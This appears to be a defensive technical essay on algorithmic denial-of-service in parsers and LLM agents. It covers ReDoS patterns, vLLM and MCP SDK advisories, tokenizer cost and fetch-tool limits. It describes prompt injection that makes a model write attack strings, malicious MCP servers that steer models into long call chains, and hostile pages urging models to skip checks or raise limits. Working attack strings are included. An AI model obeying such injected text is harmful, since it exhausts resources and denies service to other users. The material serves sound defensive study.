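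Keyed hashing removes the cause of the collision attack. The program chooses a random secret and computes each hash from both the secret and the name, so an attacker who doesn't know the secret can't work out which names will collide. In 2003, Crosby and Wallach recommended choosing hash functions at random. SipHash, a keyed function published in 2012, was designed to be fast on short texts such as names, and Expat uses it.

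The protection depends on how hard the secret is to guess. Expat long used only 4 to 8 random bytes, depending on the computer, although SipHash accepts 16. Four bytes allow about 4.3 billion secrets, few enough for a computer to try them all. In April 2026, Pipping announced the change to 16 bytes in *Expat 2.8.0 released, includes security fixes*. The release also deprecated a function that let programs set their own, shorter secret. According to the change log, using that function should count as a vulnerability.

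Even with a good secret, a set of names could collide by chance, although this is extremely improbable. A balanced search tree avoids that possibility. It keeps the names in order and needs about n log₂ n comparisons for any n names, or roughly 3.5 million for 200,000 names.

### Stopping the work after a fixed time

A time budget changes neither the text nor the algorithm. The program starts the operation and stops it if it takes too long.

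In C#, a developer can set a maximum time for each regular expression match. According to Bhuiyan and colleagues, the number of steps between clock checks is at most proportional to the text's length, so a match can overrun only slightly. When time runs out, the match ends with an error. The timeout doesn't limit the rest of the program, including any slow loops that process the same text.

PHP limits the matcher's steps instead of its running time, with one setting for the number of backtracks and another for the depth of recursion. A step limit gives the same result on fast and slow machines, while a time limit may reject a legitimate text because the server is busy. But a limit on each match doesn't restrict the total number of steps over many matches. This may be why PHP's matcher took more than 100 seconds on 1,979 of the patterns in the 2022 experiment, whose attack texts consisted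 of many lines.

Programs also have to handle an unfinished match correctly. PHP's matching function returns 1 for a match, 0 for no match and `false` if it reaches the limit, but an ordinary condition treats 0 and `false` alike. If a filter uses such a condition and a slow pattern to detect malicious text, an attacker can add characters that make the match reach the limit, and the filter lets the text through.

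Node.cure, a prototype by Davis and colleagues, extends time limits to a whole Node.js program. It builds the timeout into the runtime, so unlike an ordinary timer, it can interrupt any JavaScript code, including slow loops outside the matcher. Bhuiyan and colleagues report that it adds little overhead. But other users served by the same event loop still have to wait until the time is up, and code that is interrupted partway may leave data partly updated.

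A budget can also limit memory use. Since 2025, Expat has rejected documents that make it allocate both more than 64 megabytes in total and more than 100 times their own size. Before that, a document of about 250 kilobytes could make it allocate about 800 megabytes.

A time budget does little to increase how much data an attacker must send. Against the pattern `(aa*)*`, a text of 25 characters uses up a budget of 0.1 seconds. An attacker can keep one processor fully occupied by sending ten such texts a second, which is 250 characters plus the surrounding requests. With a linear-time matcher and a pattern of 10 states, the attacker would have to send about 10 million characters a second for the same effect.

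### Choosing a remedy

A better algorithm is preferable when legitimate text can be long, as with XML attributes, or when running time grows exponentially and any safe limit would be too short. It also suits libraries, whose developers often can't know what users will need to send. A limit is simpler when a standard already sets a maximum, as for domain names, and it may be the only practical choice when nobody knows a linear-time method, as for parsing decimal integers. Time budgets are most useful when a program has to run code or patterns that its developers can't change, such as users' search patterns.

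Linear-time code still needs a limit on the total amount of text. At 100 million steps a second, matching a 10-state pattern against a billion characters takes 100 seconds.

| Remedy | Guarantee | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit | Each unit takes at most a known time | Some long but legitimate text is no longer accepted | The check comes too late, misses an entry point or allows too much for the growth rate |
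| Better algorithm | Time grows roughly in proportion to the text; for keyed hashing, with very high probability | New code, and sometimes fewer features or more memory | Another slow operation remains, the time per character is high, or an attacker guesses the secret |
| Time budget | One operation stops after a set time or number of steps | Some legitimate work ends early, and the program must handle the error | The attacker repeats the request, or the program treats an unfinished check as a success |

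## Where do LLM agents run parsers on untrusted text?

Suppose a user asks an LLM agent when a museum opens. The model picks a web address, and a program fetches the page and prepares its text. The model then reads the text and either answers or calls another tool. The table lists the parsing steps in order.

| Step | What the parser does | Who controls the text |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Splits the URL into parts and encodes the host name | The user, or the model, which may have copied a link from another page |
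| Redirect | Does the same with the new address | The remote server |
| Headers | Separates the fields and reads values such as the content type | The remote server |
| Character decoding | Turns bytes into characters | The remote server |
| HTML | Builds a tree of elements | The page's author |
| Conversion | Turns the tree into Markdown | The page's author |
| Tokens | Splits the text into the pieces that the model reads | Mostly the page's author |
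| Reply | Looks for tool calls in the model's output | The model |
| Tool | Reads the arguments of the call | The model |

The parsers from the redirect through tokenization read text that the remote server sent, so a hostile page can reach them directly. The last two parsers read only what the model has written, so a page has to induce the model to write the harmful text, for example with a hidden instruction, which is called prompt injection. Someone who uses the agent can also try asking the model for that text.

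### Fetching and parsing the page

A hostile server could exploit Python's slow domain-name decoder when an agent follows a redirect. Web servers' header limits, such as nginx's 8 KB, apply to requests, so they don't protect an agent reading a response. The agent's own HTTP library has to limit response headers. Character decoding is less of a concern because a decoder normally reads each byte once.

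OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and control through chat apps, has a `web_fetch` tool that downloads a page and extracts the readable text. According to OSV's *GHSA-p536-vvpp-9mc8* (2026), a page with an extremely large body or deeply nested HTML could use up the memory of the Gateway, OpenClaw's central process, or make that process unresponsive. An attacker only has to get a user, or an automated task that uses the tool, to fetch the page. An agent that follows links by itself may fetch it without anyone choosing to.

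OSV gives no timings or growth rate, and NVD's *CVE-2026-28394* mentions only memory, so it is unclear whether nested pages also took superlinear time to parse, as they did in Go's HTML parser. Version 2026.2.15 limits the size of the downloaded body before any HTML parsing and adds checks that stop abnormal pages from reaching the parser.

Aikido (2026), a security company, found a slow regular expression in html-dom-parser, a JavaScript library that turns HTML into a tree. The library uses the expression to find `<head>` and `<body>` tags, and it accepts any characters until it reaches a `>`. A page that repeats `<head` without ever closing it can cause the same repeated searches as unfinished tags did in Python's html.parser. Aikido calls the running time polynomial and the risk low. A remote page could trigger the flaw in any agent that used versions 5.0.0 to 5.1.7, and version 5.1.8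 fixes it.

### Markdown in both directions

Many agents convert pages to Markdown because it keeps headings and links but is much shorter than HTML. A converter can work from the HTML parser's tree or use regular expressions to replace tags in the raw page. INCIBE's *CVE-2020-26307* (2024) reports that every available version of HTML2Markdown, a JavaScript converter, contains at least one pattern vulnerable to ReDoS. No patch was known when INCIBE published the record in October 2024. Such a converter receives the page directly, so an agent using HTML2Markdown would have only a length limit or a time budget to protect it.

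Agents also parse Markdown. They read documentation written in it, and the program that displays the model's reply usually converts the reply from Markdown to formatted text. In 2026, several Markdown parsers had flaws that could make their running time grow faster than linearly with input length.

The JavaScript parser markdown-it had two flaws that let crafted text slow it down. GitLab's *CVE-2026-2327* (2026) describes a pattern that looks for a run of asterisks at the end of a text. A long run followed by another character slows it down just as white space slowed Stack Overflow's matcher. Version 14.1.1 fixes this flaw. The other affects only programs that turn on typographic quotation marks. Docker's *CVE-2026-48988* shows that markdown-it replaced straight quotes one at a time and built a new copy of the string for each. A text of 100,000 quotes would therefore make it copy about 10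 billion characters.

The Python parser mistune had a quadratic search for the end of a link's text. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-49851* explains that version 3.3.0 moves the parser's position forward after a failed search so that it does not reread the same text. SecureLayer7 also lists two other quadratic flaws in mistune, one in its formatting plugins and one in its handling of link definitions. Red Hat's *Bug 2492304 (CVE-2026-49851)* (2026) rates the link flaw as high severity. Li and colleagues had described this kind of mistake in other Markdown parsers five years earlier.

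Anyone who can submit Markdown to a service that uses these parsers can trigger the flaws. If an agent parses Markdown from a remote page, an attacker can trigger them directly by putting the malicious text in the page. If the agent parses only the model's reply, the attacker has to use the page to get the model to write thousands of asterisks, quotes or brackets.

### Why tokenizers slow down on unbroken text

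A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are common words or parts of words. Many tokenizers use a method called byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters and repeatedly joins neighbouring pieces, following a ranked list of pairs that its developers derived from a large collection of text:

```
pieces = the characters of the word
repeat:
    look at every pair of neighbouring pieces
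    find the pair that ranks highest in the list
    stop if no pair is in the list
    join that pair into one piece
```

Suppose the list contains l+o, lo+w, e+r and low+er, in that order. The word "lower" starts as five pieces with four neighbouring pairs. The tokenizer joins l and o, then lo and w, then e and r, and finally low and er. Each join leaves one fewer pair to check, so the tokenizer checks 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 pairs in all. For a word of w characters that becomes a single token, the total is w(w − 1)/2. A long word that becomes many tokens still takes quadratic time, because the number of joins grows with the word's length.

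This is harmless on ordinary English because the tokenizer first splits the text at spaces and punctuation, then processes each word separately. A text of 100,000 letters in five-letter words requires about 200,000 looks. But the method doesn't limit the length of a word, so the same letters without a break count as one word and could require about 5 billion looks, or 50 seconds at the 100 million steps a second assumed earlier.

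A page can contain a string with very few breaks, so an attacker can reach the tokenizer directly. Some legitimate text, such as a DNA sequence or a long passage in Thai, which doesn't put spaces between words, also has very few breaks.

A faster algorithm keeps the pairs in a priority queue, which gives the highest-ranked pair without searching all the others. Joining two pieces changes only the neighboring pairs, so the work for a word of w letters grows roughly as w log w, or under 2 million steps for 100,000 letters. The tokenizer can also cut long words into pieces of at most 1,000 letters. The 100 pieces then take about 50 million looks, or half a second. Cutting can change a few tokens, but the model can still read the text. Joining every copy of the chosen pair in one pass is faster on repetitive strings, but an attacker can respond by varying the letters.

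### Nine reports about one library

In 2025, researchers reported at least nine ReDoS flaws in Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for loading and running models. None of the flaws, as described, involves joining pairs, and most would not affect an agent that only reads web pages.

Three of the vulnerabilities are in code that prepares text. GitLab's *CVE-2025-1194* (2025) describes a pattern with exponential running time in the tokenizer for GPT-NeoX-Japanese, a Japanese model. GitLab's *CVE-2025-6638* (2025) concerns malformed language codes in the tokenizer for Marian, a family of translation models. GitLab's *CVE-2025-6051* (2025) concerns long strings of digits in a function that normalises numbers, for example for text-to-speech. A remote page could trigger any of these directly only if an agent passes the page's text to the affected model or function. Otherwise, the attacker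 has to be a user of a service that passes text to it.

Two others are in code that reads files belonging to a model. GitLab's *CVE-2025-5197* (2025) gives the pattern `/[^/]*___([^/]*)/`, which the library used to convert the names of a model's weights from one format to another. Here `[^/]` matches any character except a slash, so both loops accept underscores. If a slash is followed by k underscores and no second slash, the matcher tries about k²/2 combinations. For 10,000 underscores, that is 50 million combinations, which take half a second. Vulners' *CVE-2025-3264 Regular Expression Denial of Service (ReDoS) in huggingface/transformers* describes another slow pattern in the function that finds which libraries a model's Python code imports. To exploit either flaw, an attacker would have to publish a harmful model file and persuade someone to load it. If the victim also runs the code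 in that file, that code is a greater danger than the slow pattern.

GitLab's *CVE-2025-2099* (2025) describes a flaw in a helper function for the library's own tests, which a running service has little reason to call. vuln.today's *CVE-2025-2099* also lists CVE-2025-3262 and CVE-2025-6921, both with a severity score of 7.5, but does not identify the text involved. The ninth flaw is in code for the Donut model, in a function that reads a model's output.

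### Placeholders for images and sound

Many developers run their models with vLLM, an open-source program that loads a model onto graphics processors and answers requests from users and agents. Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal accepts images and sound as well as text, and its prompts contain a placeholder for each image or sound clip. Before the model reads a prompt, vLLM replaces each placeholder with as many tokens as the image or clip requires.

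vLLM used to replace a prompt's placeholders one at a time and build a new list of all the tokens after each replacement. If a prompt consists of k placeholders that each become m tokens, the list grows from k to km tokens and vLLM copies it k times, which adds up to about (m + 1)k²/2 copied tokens. For 10,000 placeholders, that is 100 million if each placeholder becomes one token and about 5 billion if each becomes 100.

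OSV's *GHSA-vc6m-hm49-g9qg* (2025) gives these timings:

| Placeholders | Time | Ratio to the line above |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.136 s | |
| 1,600 | 0.616 s | 4.5 |
| 3,200 | 2.707 s | 4.4 |
| 6,400 | 11.854 s | 4.4 |

The growth in these numbers is close to quadratic, although the advisory calls it exponential. The last doubling gives an exponent of 2.13, and at that rate 10,000 placeholders would take about 30 seconds. OSV recommends reading through the prompt once and adding each token to a new list, which takes linear time. With 10,000 placeholders of 100 tokens each, the program then writes a million tokens instead of copying 5 billion. The flaw, CVE-2025-46560, affected vLLM versions 0.8.0 to 0.8.4 and was fixed in version 0.8.5.

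In the attack that OSV describes, a user of the service puts the placeholders in a request. A remote page could cause the same attack only if the agent copied the page's text into the prompt unchanged and the tokenizer treated written-out placeholders as real ones. A careful agent prevents this anyway, because page text that is treated as a control token can cause worse problems than delay.

### Reading the model's reply

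To call a tool, a model writes the call as text, which another parser then has to find. Some models write calls in the style of Python function calls, for example `[opening_hours(museum='Louvre', day='Monday')]`. vLLM checked for this format with a long regular expression. The part for an argument matched a name, an equals sign and then `.*`, which accepts any characters, including commas, parentheses and the start of another call.

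OSV's *GHSA-w6q7-j642-7c25* (2025) describes an attack string that begins with `[A(A=` and then repeats a piece of eight characters: a tab, `)A(A=,` and another tab. At each closing parenthesis after the first, the matcher can treat the parenthesis as part of a value or end the call there. If it ends the call, the comma and the two tabs in front of the parenthesis can fit the pattern in four ways. That makes five choices for each copy, and none of them leads to a match. Every two copies add 16 characters and should therefore multiply the time by 25. The published measurements agree well with this:

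| Characters | Time | Ratio to the line above |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 0.001 s | |
| 54 | 0.025 s | 25 |
| 70 | 0.52 s | 21 |
| 86 | 13.3 s | 26 |
| 102 | 319 s | 24 |

At this rate, a 134-character input would take more than two days. A length limit could hardly have helped, because keeping the delay below 0.1 seconds would have meant capping inputs at about 60 characters, and an ordinary call with a few arguments is longer than that.

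The delay can also tie up GPU memory. While vLLM handles a request, it keeps the model's intermediate results for the text so far, and according to OSV, vLLM may not release them until the match ends. Several stuck requests could therefore leave too little memory for other users.

The flaw, CVE-2025-48887, affected versions from 0.6.4 until the fix in 0.9.0. The fix reduced the growth in running time from exponential to quadratic, but according to the advisory, the pattern "may still be problematic". Quadratic growth is harmless on a string of about 100 characters but might not be on a reply of 100,000 characters, which would take a model a long time to write.

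A user of the service can exploit the flaw by asking the model to repeat the string. The text of a page never goes through this parser, so a remote page would need prompt injection to exploit it. Either attack works only if the server uses this parser, because vLLM has others for models that write their calls differently.

The Donut flaw in Transformers belongs to the same step. Donut is a model that reads an image of a document, such as a receipt, and outputs its contents in a marked-up form, which a function called `token2json()` converts to JSON. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-3933* (2025) reports that a pattern in this function could backtrack excessively, and that Transformers 4.52.1 fixed the flaw. An attacker might exploit it with a document containing text that Donut would copy into its output. The text would not necessarily have to instruct the model, since Donut is designed to copy text, but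 INCIBE does not report testing such a document.

### The MCP TypeScript SDK

Once the agent has found a tool call, it often sends the call to another program. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard for this. An MCP server offers tools that the agent can call. It also offers resources that the agent can read, such as files or database records, each with an address called a URI. The MCP TypeScript SDK is a library for writing MCP servers and the clients that connect to them.

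A server can describe many resources at once with a template. For example, `museum://exhibits{/id*}` stands for the addresses of any number of exhibits, and the asterisk marks the part that may be a list. The SDK turned this part of the template into the following pattern, where `(?:` only groups items:

`([^/]+(?:,[^/]+)*)`

The pattern is supposed to match a list such as `3,7,12`. It accepts one or more characters other than a slash, followed by any number of groups that each begin with a comma. Because a comma is also a character other than a slash, the matcher can treat each comma as either a separator or part of an item, so it can divide a list with c commas in 2ᶜ ways. If an attacker ends a long list with a slash that the template doesn't allow, the matcher tries them all. A list of single digits with 30 commas has 61 characters, but the matcher can divide it in more than a billion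 ways, which take at least 11 seconds to try.

Miggo, a security company, shows the repaired pattern, `([^/,]+(?:,[^/,]+)*)`. An item can no longer contain a comma, so the pattern can match each list in only one way. The two added commas remove the exponential growth without a length limit.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-0621* (2026) lists every version before 1.25.2 as affected and gives the flaw a severity score of 7.5. Servers are exposed if they use this kind of template and accept requests from untrusted clients, which can send the URI in an ordinary request to read a resource. Since the server runs on Node.js, one slow match delays every other client.

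A web page might reach the same pattern in two ways. It can induce the model to request the harmful URI, so the client that sends it is a trusted agent. In older versions of the SDK, the page may also have been able to send the URI without involving a model. OSV's *CVE-2025-66414* describes a separate flaw that let a malicious website make its domain name point to the user's own computer. The browser then treated an MCP server on that computer as part of the website and let the site's scripts contact it. The flaw affected servers that accepted HTTP connections without authentication, and version 1.24.0 fixed it. Before then, a script could have used this access to read a resource with a slow URI. No published test combines the two flaws, and the attack would have harmed only the user of that computer.

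Agent software contains other slow patterns at this stage. Xu and colleagues used PufferDoS to exploit some in LangChain and in Pydantic, a library that checks whether data has the expected form.

### When outsiders supply the pattern

The developer of an MCP server writes the template, so an attacker can choose only the text matched against the pattern. In another OpenClaw flaw, an outsider could supply part of the pattern itself. OpenClaw can receive messages through Feishu, a workplace chat app that sends extra data about each mention of another account. OpenClaw used this data in a regular expression to remove the mention from the message.

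According to GCVE's *GHSA-c6hr-w26q-c636* (2026), an attacker could block message processing by putting nested repetition into this data. For example, they could use `(a+)+b` as a name and then send a message containing a long run of a's. The same mistake let special characters in the data delete other parts of a message before the model received it. A name of `.*` would match a whole line. A linear-time matcher would have prevented the delay but not the deletion. The usual fix for both problems is to escape the special characters so that the matcher treats them literally.

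Version 2026.2.19 fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-22178. The attacker had to be able to message the agent through Feishu, and a web page could not trigger the flaw.

### What a page can make a model write

An attacker has less control over text that a model writes than over text on a page, because the model may not follow the attacker's instruction or may copy the string incorrectly. Small copying errors would often not matter. The attack strings against vLLM and the MCP SDK, for example, repeat a short piece many times, so one repetition more or less changes the delay but does not prevent it.

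Length is a greater obstacle to attacks through model output. If a model writes 400 characters a second, it takes about a quarter of a second to write the 102 characters that stalled vLLM for more than five minutes. A 100,000-character string for a quadratic parser takes more than four minutes to write, and many services would end the reply before then. Flaws with exponential growth are therefore the main concern in parsers that read model output, while a page that reaches a parser directly can also exploit quadratic flaws.

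Limiting page length does little to stop attacks in which the model writes the malicious string. An instruction to repeat a short piece 50 times is shorter than the string it produces, and the complete string for the MCP flaw would fit in a sentence. The parser that reads the model's reply therefore needs its own protection, such as the repaired MCP pattern, which has almost no downside for users.

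None of these advisories reports a test in which a web page induced a model to write an attack string. The vLLM measurements, for example, come from running the pattern directly on prepared text, so they show how slow the parser is but not how often an attacker could get that text to it.

There is no known public report of a real attack using any of these flaws. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-0621* (2026) shows that the MCP flaw was not in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, and gives an estimated probability of exploitation below 1%. However, NVD's *CVE-2026-0621* (2026) links to a public example of how to exploit it. For vLLM's placeholder flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2025-46560* includes an assessment that found a public demonstration but no active exploitation, though it dates from the day after the flaw was published, when there had been little time for attacks. Operators could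 also mistake an attack for an ordinary fault, because a stalled agent looks much the same whether the text that slowed it was hostile or merely unusual.

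## Do the limits in agent software apply early enough?

An LLM agent usually reads the web through a fetch tool, which downloads a page, converts it to text and returns the text to the model. The documentation for these tools describes limits on page size, characters or tokens returned, redirects and waiting time. A limit protects a parser only if it takes effect before the parser starts, so when each limit applies matters as much as its value.

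### The reference fetch server

The MCP project publishes a reference fetch server. PyPI's *Fetch MCP Server* gives its default limit as 5,000 characters per reply. If a page is longer, the model can ask for the next part by sending a starting position, called `start_index`. A copy of an earlier version of the code on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, works in this order:

```
download the whole page
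convert the HTML to Markdown
if the Markdown is longer than the limit:
    return one part of it, beginning at start_index
```

This late truncation protects the model's context window, the amount of text the model can read at once, but it happens after the parser has processed the whole page. The million-character page of nested `<div>` tags contains no text for the character limit to cut, yet a parser without a depth limit needs about 200 seconds to process it at the speed assumed earlier.

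A low character limit can increase the parsing work. The server doesn't keep the converted page, so it downloads and converts everything again for each part. If a page yields 100,000 characters, the model needs 20 calls to read it, and a 2-second conversion takes 40 seconds in total. In this version, the server's response also includes an instruction to request more text, even after the last part. A model that always followed this instruction would keep fetching the page and receive nothing new.

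The limit doesn't fully protect the context window either. Before fetching a page, the server reads the site's robots.txt, a file that lists which pages automated visitors may fetch. If the file disallows the page, this version copies the whole file into its error message without limiting its length. A hostile site could therefore use a long robots.txt to send the model far more than 5,000 characters.

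Other tools also set limits mainly to protect the model's context window. Glama's *Smart WebFetch MCP Server* describes a tool that prevents "context window flooding" by checking a page's size before fetching it. The check is a separate function, and its description in Glama's *smart-webfetch-mcp* includes an instruction to always call it first. The model can fail to call it, or a hostile page can include instructions to skip it.

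### What a timeout covers

Glama's *Fetch MCP Server* describes a newer version of the reference server. That version waits at most 30 seconds for a connection and for each read of the response, but sets no limit on the whole download. A hostile server that sends a few bytes every 29 seconds never triggers the timeout and can keep the download going for 48 minutes with 100 such pieces. The model can raise the timeout to 10 minutes per read.

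A network timeout applies only until the last byte arrives. According to the documentation, it does not cover HTML extraction. In the newer version, if Node.js is available, the server extracts a page's main text by running Mozilla's Readability.js in a separate process, which it kills after 30 seconds. The server can answer other requests in the meantime.

After killing the process, however, the server passes the same page to an extractor written in Python, and the documentation lists no time limit for it. An attacker can look for a page that stalls both parsers, although a page that stalls one may be harmless to the other. The server also runs Readability.js a second time if a hidden part of the page contains more text than the first run extracted, and an attacker can easily add such a part.

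A timer around the whole tool call can't interrupt a parse in the same event loop. Real Python's *python news august 2026* (2026) reports that version 2 of the MCP Python SDK moves ordinary functions to worker threads, so they no longer block the loop. The timer can then report a failure on time, but Python has no way to kill a thread, so the parse continues in the background. In the usual build of CPython, only one thread can run Python code at a time, and a regular expression match keeps other threads waiting until it finishes. One slow match in a worker thread can still stall the event loop.

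Even a timer for the whole call can omit a step. In FastMCP, a framework for MCP servers, the deadline on certain requests didn't include the time spent looking up domain names. FastMCP's *v4.2.0* lists a fix for this and a new maximum running time for its code sandbox.

### Limits on page size

A byte limit protects the parser only if the program counts bytes as they arrive, and several tools have failed to do this correctly.

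LM Studio's *CHANGELOG v2* describes a web-research plugin for LM Studio, a program that runs models on a user's own computer. The plugin had a 50 KB limit but loaded the whole page into memory before checking the limit, and large pages crashed the program that ran the plugin. Another function in the plugin had no limit and used about five to ten times as much memory as the page.

mcp-searxng, another MCP server, had a limit of 5 MiB. According to GitLab's *GHSA-xcqx-9jf5-w339* (2026), it relied on the length that the remote server stated in reply to a preliminary request. If the remote server stated no length, the tool downloaded a page of any size. A hostile server could also state a small length first and then send a large page. Apache's web crawler Nutch did count bytes, but when a page arrived in chunks it never updated the counter. Apache Nutch's *protocol-http does not respect the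 maximum content-size for chunked responses* explains that the check could therefore succeed only if a single chunk exceeded the whole limit.

A limit low enough to protect memory may be far too high for a parser. *fetch mcp* documents a default maximum of 10 MB per response to prevent memory exhaustion. Most computers can easily hold 10 MB, but a quadratic parser with c = 1 would take nearly 13 days to parse a single unit of that length.

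The web tool in Folderbot, an open-source assistant, shows how an agent can be exposed to a parser's flaws. It sets a 30-second network timeout and passes the full response text to BeautifulSoup, a library for reading web pages, set to use Python's html.parser. On a Python version without the 2025 fix, a 360,000-character page could occupy that parser for an hour.

### A sound order

*Safe Fetch MCP Server* documents a better order. It applies a byte limit and timeouts to the response, then converts the HTML to Markdown. A complete sequence needs a few more checks:

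| Stage | Limit | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Address and redirects | Length of each host name, number of redirects | The domain-name decoder |
| Download | Bytes received, bytes after decompression, total time | Memory and all later parsers |
| HTML parsing | Length of each tag, number of attributes, nesting depth | The HTML parser |
| Conversion | Processor time and memory | The rest of the agent |
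| Before tokenization | Total characters, length of each unbroken word | The tokenizer |
| Result | Number of tokens | The model's context window |

No single limit in the table replaces the others. An agent that allows only five redirects can still spend nearly six minutes decoding host names if Python's old decoder needs 70 seconds for each new one. Limits on page size and tag length don't prevent quadratic work on nested tags, so the parser also needs a depth limit.

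The per-unit limits are the hardest to add from outside the parser. A fetch tool could scan the page first and reject it if too many characters follow a `<` without a `>`. But scripts also use these signs for "less than" and "greater than", so this check would reject some ordinary pages. A tool that relies on someone else's parser may have to use a lower limit on page size and a limit on processor time instead.

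The last two rows also depend on each other. A program can't count tokens without running the tokenizer, so it should first cut the text to a generous character limit and then to the exact token limit.

For an agent with a narrow job, the earliest limit is a list of permitted sites. The newer reference server can limit requests to named hosts, such as `docs.python.org`, and it checks every redirect before following it, so pages from other sites never reach the parser.

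Messages between agents and tools also need limits. Releasebot's *MCP Python SDK Updates & Release Notes* gives a default maximum of 1 MiB for each event in a tool server's streamed reply. Releasebot's *MCP TypeScript SDK Updates & Release Notes* lists a new option that limits the number of elements in a tool call's arguments. These limits protect the program that receives the message, but a fetch server has already parsed the page by the time it sends one.

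### Resources that accumulate

A limit on one request does not restrict how much data the agent stores afterwards. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) studied this problem in 20 popular open-source agents. Their tool, AgentDoS, searches an agent's code for places where users can make the agent store data without a size limit. A language model then writes prompts intended to fill that storage, and AgentDoS revises the most promising ones until the agent stops responding. The tool found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of the agents.

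Luo and colleagues distinguish three lifetimes of resources:

| Lifetime | When the agent releases the resource | Example of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived | After one request | Ask the agent to load the same large file 1,000 times |
| Long-lived | At the end of the chat session | Keep adding to a conversation history held in memory |
| Full-lifecycle | Never | Download files in one session after another |

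One agent limited each session to about ten requests and used a download timeout of 30 seconds, which in practice limited each file to about 300 MB. It never deleted the files. By default, the researchers gave each agent a 10 GB disk, which 34 such downloads would fill. An attacker could make that many downloads in four sessions without exceeding either limit. The attacker can also stop just before the disk is full, so that an ordinary user's next download triggers the failure and appears to be its cause.

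The model's context window sometimes limits memory use by accident. In one case that Luo and colleagues checked by hand, the conversation would have exceeded the context window before the agent ran out of memory. Another agent kept the full history but by default did not send it to the model, so the history could grow without reaching that limit.

The study concerns memory and disk space, not processor time, and its attackers type prompts directly into the agent's public web interface. It does not show that a remote page could exploit the same flaws. It does cover one parser problem, which is that BeautifulSoup can use too much memory on deeply nested HTML. The test files included a 100 MB page with about 15 million levels. The researchers gave each agent only the minimum hardware it required. A larger server would take longer to fill, but it would still fill eventually if the agent never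 released the resources it used.

AutoGPT, one of the agents tested, now limits each download to 100 MB and each task's directory to 1 GB, and deletes the directory when the task ends. The directory limit stops one task from accumulating many permitted downloads. Ten tasks running at once could still fill a 10 GB disk, so the operator also needs a limit for the whole machine. The download limit is also far too high to protect a parser that takes quadratic time.

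### Retries

A parse stops using processor time when it ends, but the load can accumulate if an agent retries while earlier parses are still running. Suppose a page takes 10 minutes to parse, and the tool reports a timeout after 30 seconds but leaves the worker thread running. If the model retries after each timeout, 20 parses are running by the end of the 10 minutes. Because they share the processor, they all take longer than 10 minutes.

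The reference server returns errors as text so that the model can choose its next action. This helps when an address is wrong or a connection fails, but retrying after a parser timeout is usually pointless because the same text will take about as long again. The tool should report a parsing timeout as a separate kind of error, and the agent should refuse to parse the same page again during the task. A limit on total processing time per task would also protect against an attacker who changes the page slightly before each attempt.

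### Tools that ask for many calls

A malicious tool can make an agent repeat its work without causing any errors. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, altered the text that MCP servers show to a model. With each call, the model had to send a segment number and a long list of values, which the server called a calibration sequence. The server then followed this procedure:

```
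if the list is incomplete:
    ask the model to send it again
else if this is not the last segment:
    ask for the next segment
else:
    return the real result
```

The server's replies can be short because the model writes most of the text. The agent still gets the correct result, so checking the final answer reveals nothing wrong. Zhou and colleagues used an automated search to find the wording that produced the longest series of calls.

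The largest increase in output was 658-fold. With a malicious server, Mistral Large wrote an average of 57,255 tokens per task on BFCL, a set of tool-use tasks, up from 87 without the attack. The ratio is this high largely because the normal output was so short. On another set of tasks, Seed-32B wrote more under attack, 85,037 tokens, but this was only a 66-fold increase because it normally wrote 1,298. Across six models and both sets of tasks, output under attack ranged from about 57,000 to 90,000 tokens.

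Each response could contain at most 16,384 tokens, but the number of responses is not restricted by that limit, so the model can write up to n times as much over n calls. The agent may also have to process earlier calls again. If each call adds s tokens and the agent rereads the whole conversation after every call, it reads s × n(n + 1)/2 tokens in total. For six calls of 10,000 tokens each, that is 210,000 tokens, unless the system reuses its earlier work.

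Zhou and colleagues also tested limits on the total number of tokens and calls in a session. These limits capped the attack's resource use but did not stop the attack, which used as much of the allowance as it could. Safety models that reviewed the whole exchange flagged the attack less than 3% of the time.

These experiments measured the resources used to run the model, not parsing time. They ran in a simulator with fixed tool results, and each task needed only one tool, so the increases may differ in real agents. *Clawdrain* (2026) examines the same kind of attack against OpenClaw agents. This matters for parsers because many calls can each stay within a limit while their total resource use keeps growing.

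### Running parsers in separate processes

The operating system can kill a process, which frees its memory and stops it from using the processor. An agent can therefore parse each page in a separate process, limit that process's processor time and memory, and wait for the result. This works even if nobody knows which input is slow or which part of the parser is responsible. If the parser starts other processes, the agent has to stop those too, as the newer reference server does.

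Running the parser in a separate process takes extra time and memory, and the agent has to copy the page to that process and the result back. The reference server's method also needs Node.js and JavaScript packages, which the server downloads on first use unless they are already installed. The installation may take up to 120 seconds. The server does not fix the versions of these packages, so two installations of the same server may run different code.

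An agent can avoid most of the start-up time by keeping a pool of processes ready, but an attacker can fill the pool. With 8 processes and a limit of 30 seconds per page, 16 slow pages a minute keep them all occupied. With a limit of 5 seconds, the attacker needs 96 a minute. The service still needs a rate limit for each user.

When a process exceeds its limit, the agent should not send the page to another parser that has no limit. It can return an error or give the second parser its own time and memory limits.

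### Do strict limits make agents fail?

Developers who spoke to Luo and colleagues described a conflict between security and usefulness. An agent reviewing scientific literature, for example, may need to download many papers, and a strict limit could prevent it from finishing. Developers also tend to keep everything, because what an agent will need later depends on the model's output during the task and is hard to predict.

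Developers' concern that limits will make legitimate tasks fail is a stronger objection to limits on downloads and storage than to limits on parsing time. A long paper may be a legitimate download, but parsing an ordinary web page rarely takes many seconds of processor time. An agent can store a large file without sending all of it to an HTML parser, so the two steps can have different limits. Luo and colleagues report the concern but do not measure how often particular limits cause such failures.

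An agent that reaches a limit can return the pages it has already processed and state which one it skipped, so that the user can decide whether to allow more. Any limit the model can raise should have a ceiling, because an attacker may use a hostile page to persuade the model to raise it. The reference server lets the model choose the network timeout for each call, up to 10 minutes. An operator can set a lower ceiling for untrusted sites and still leave the model some choice below it.
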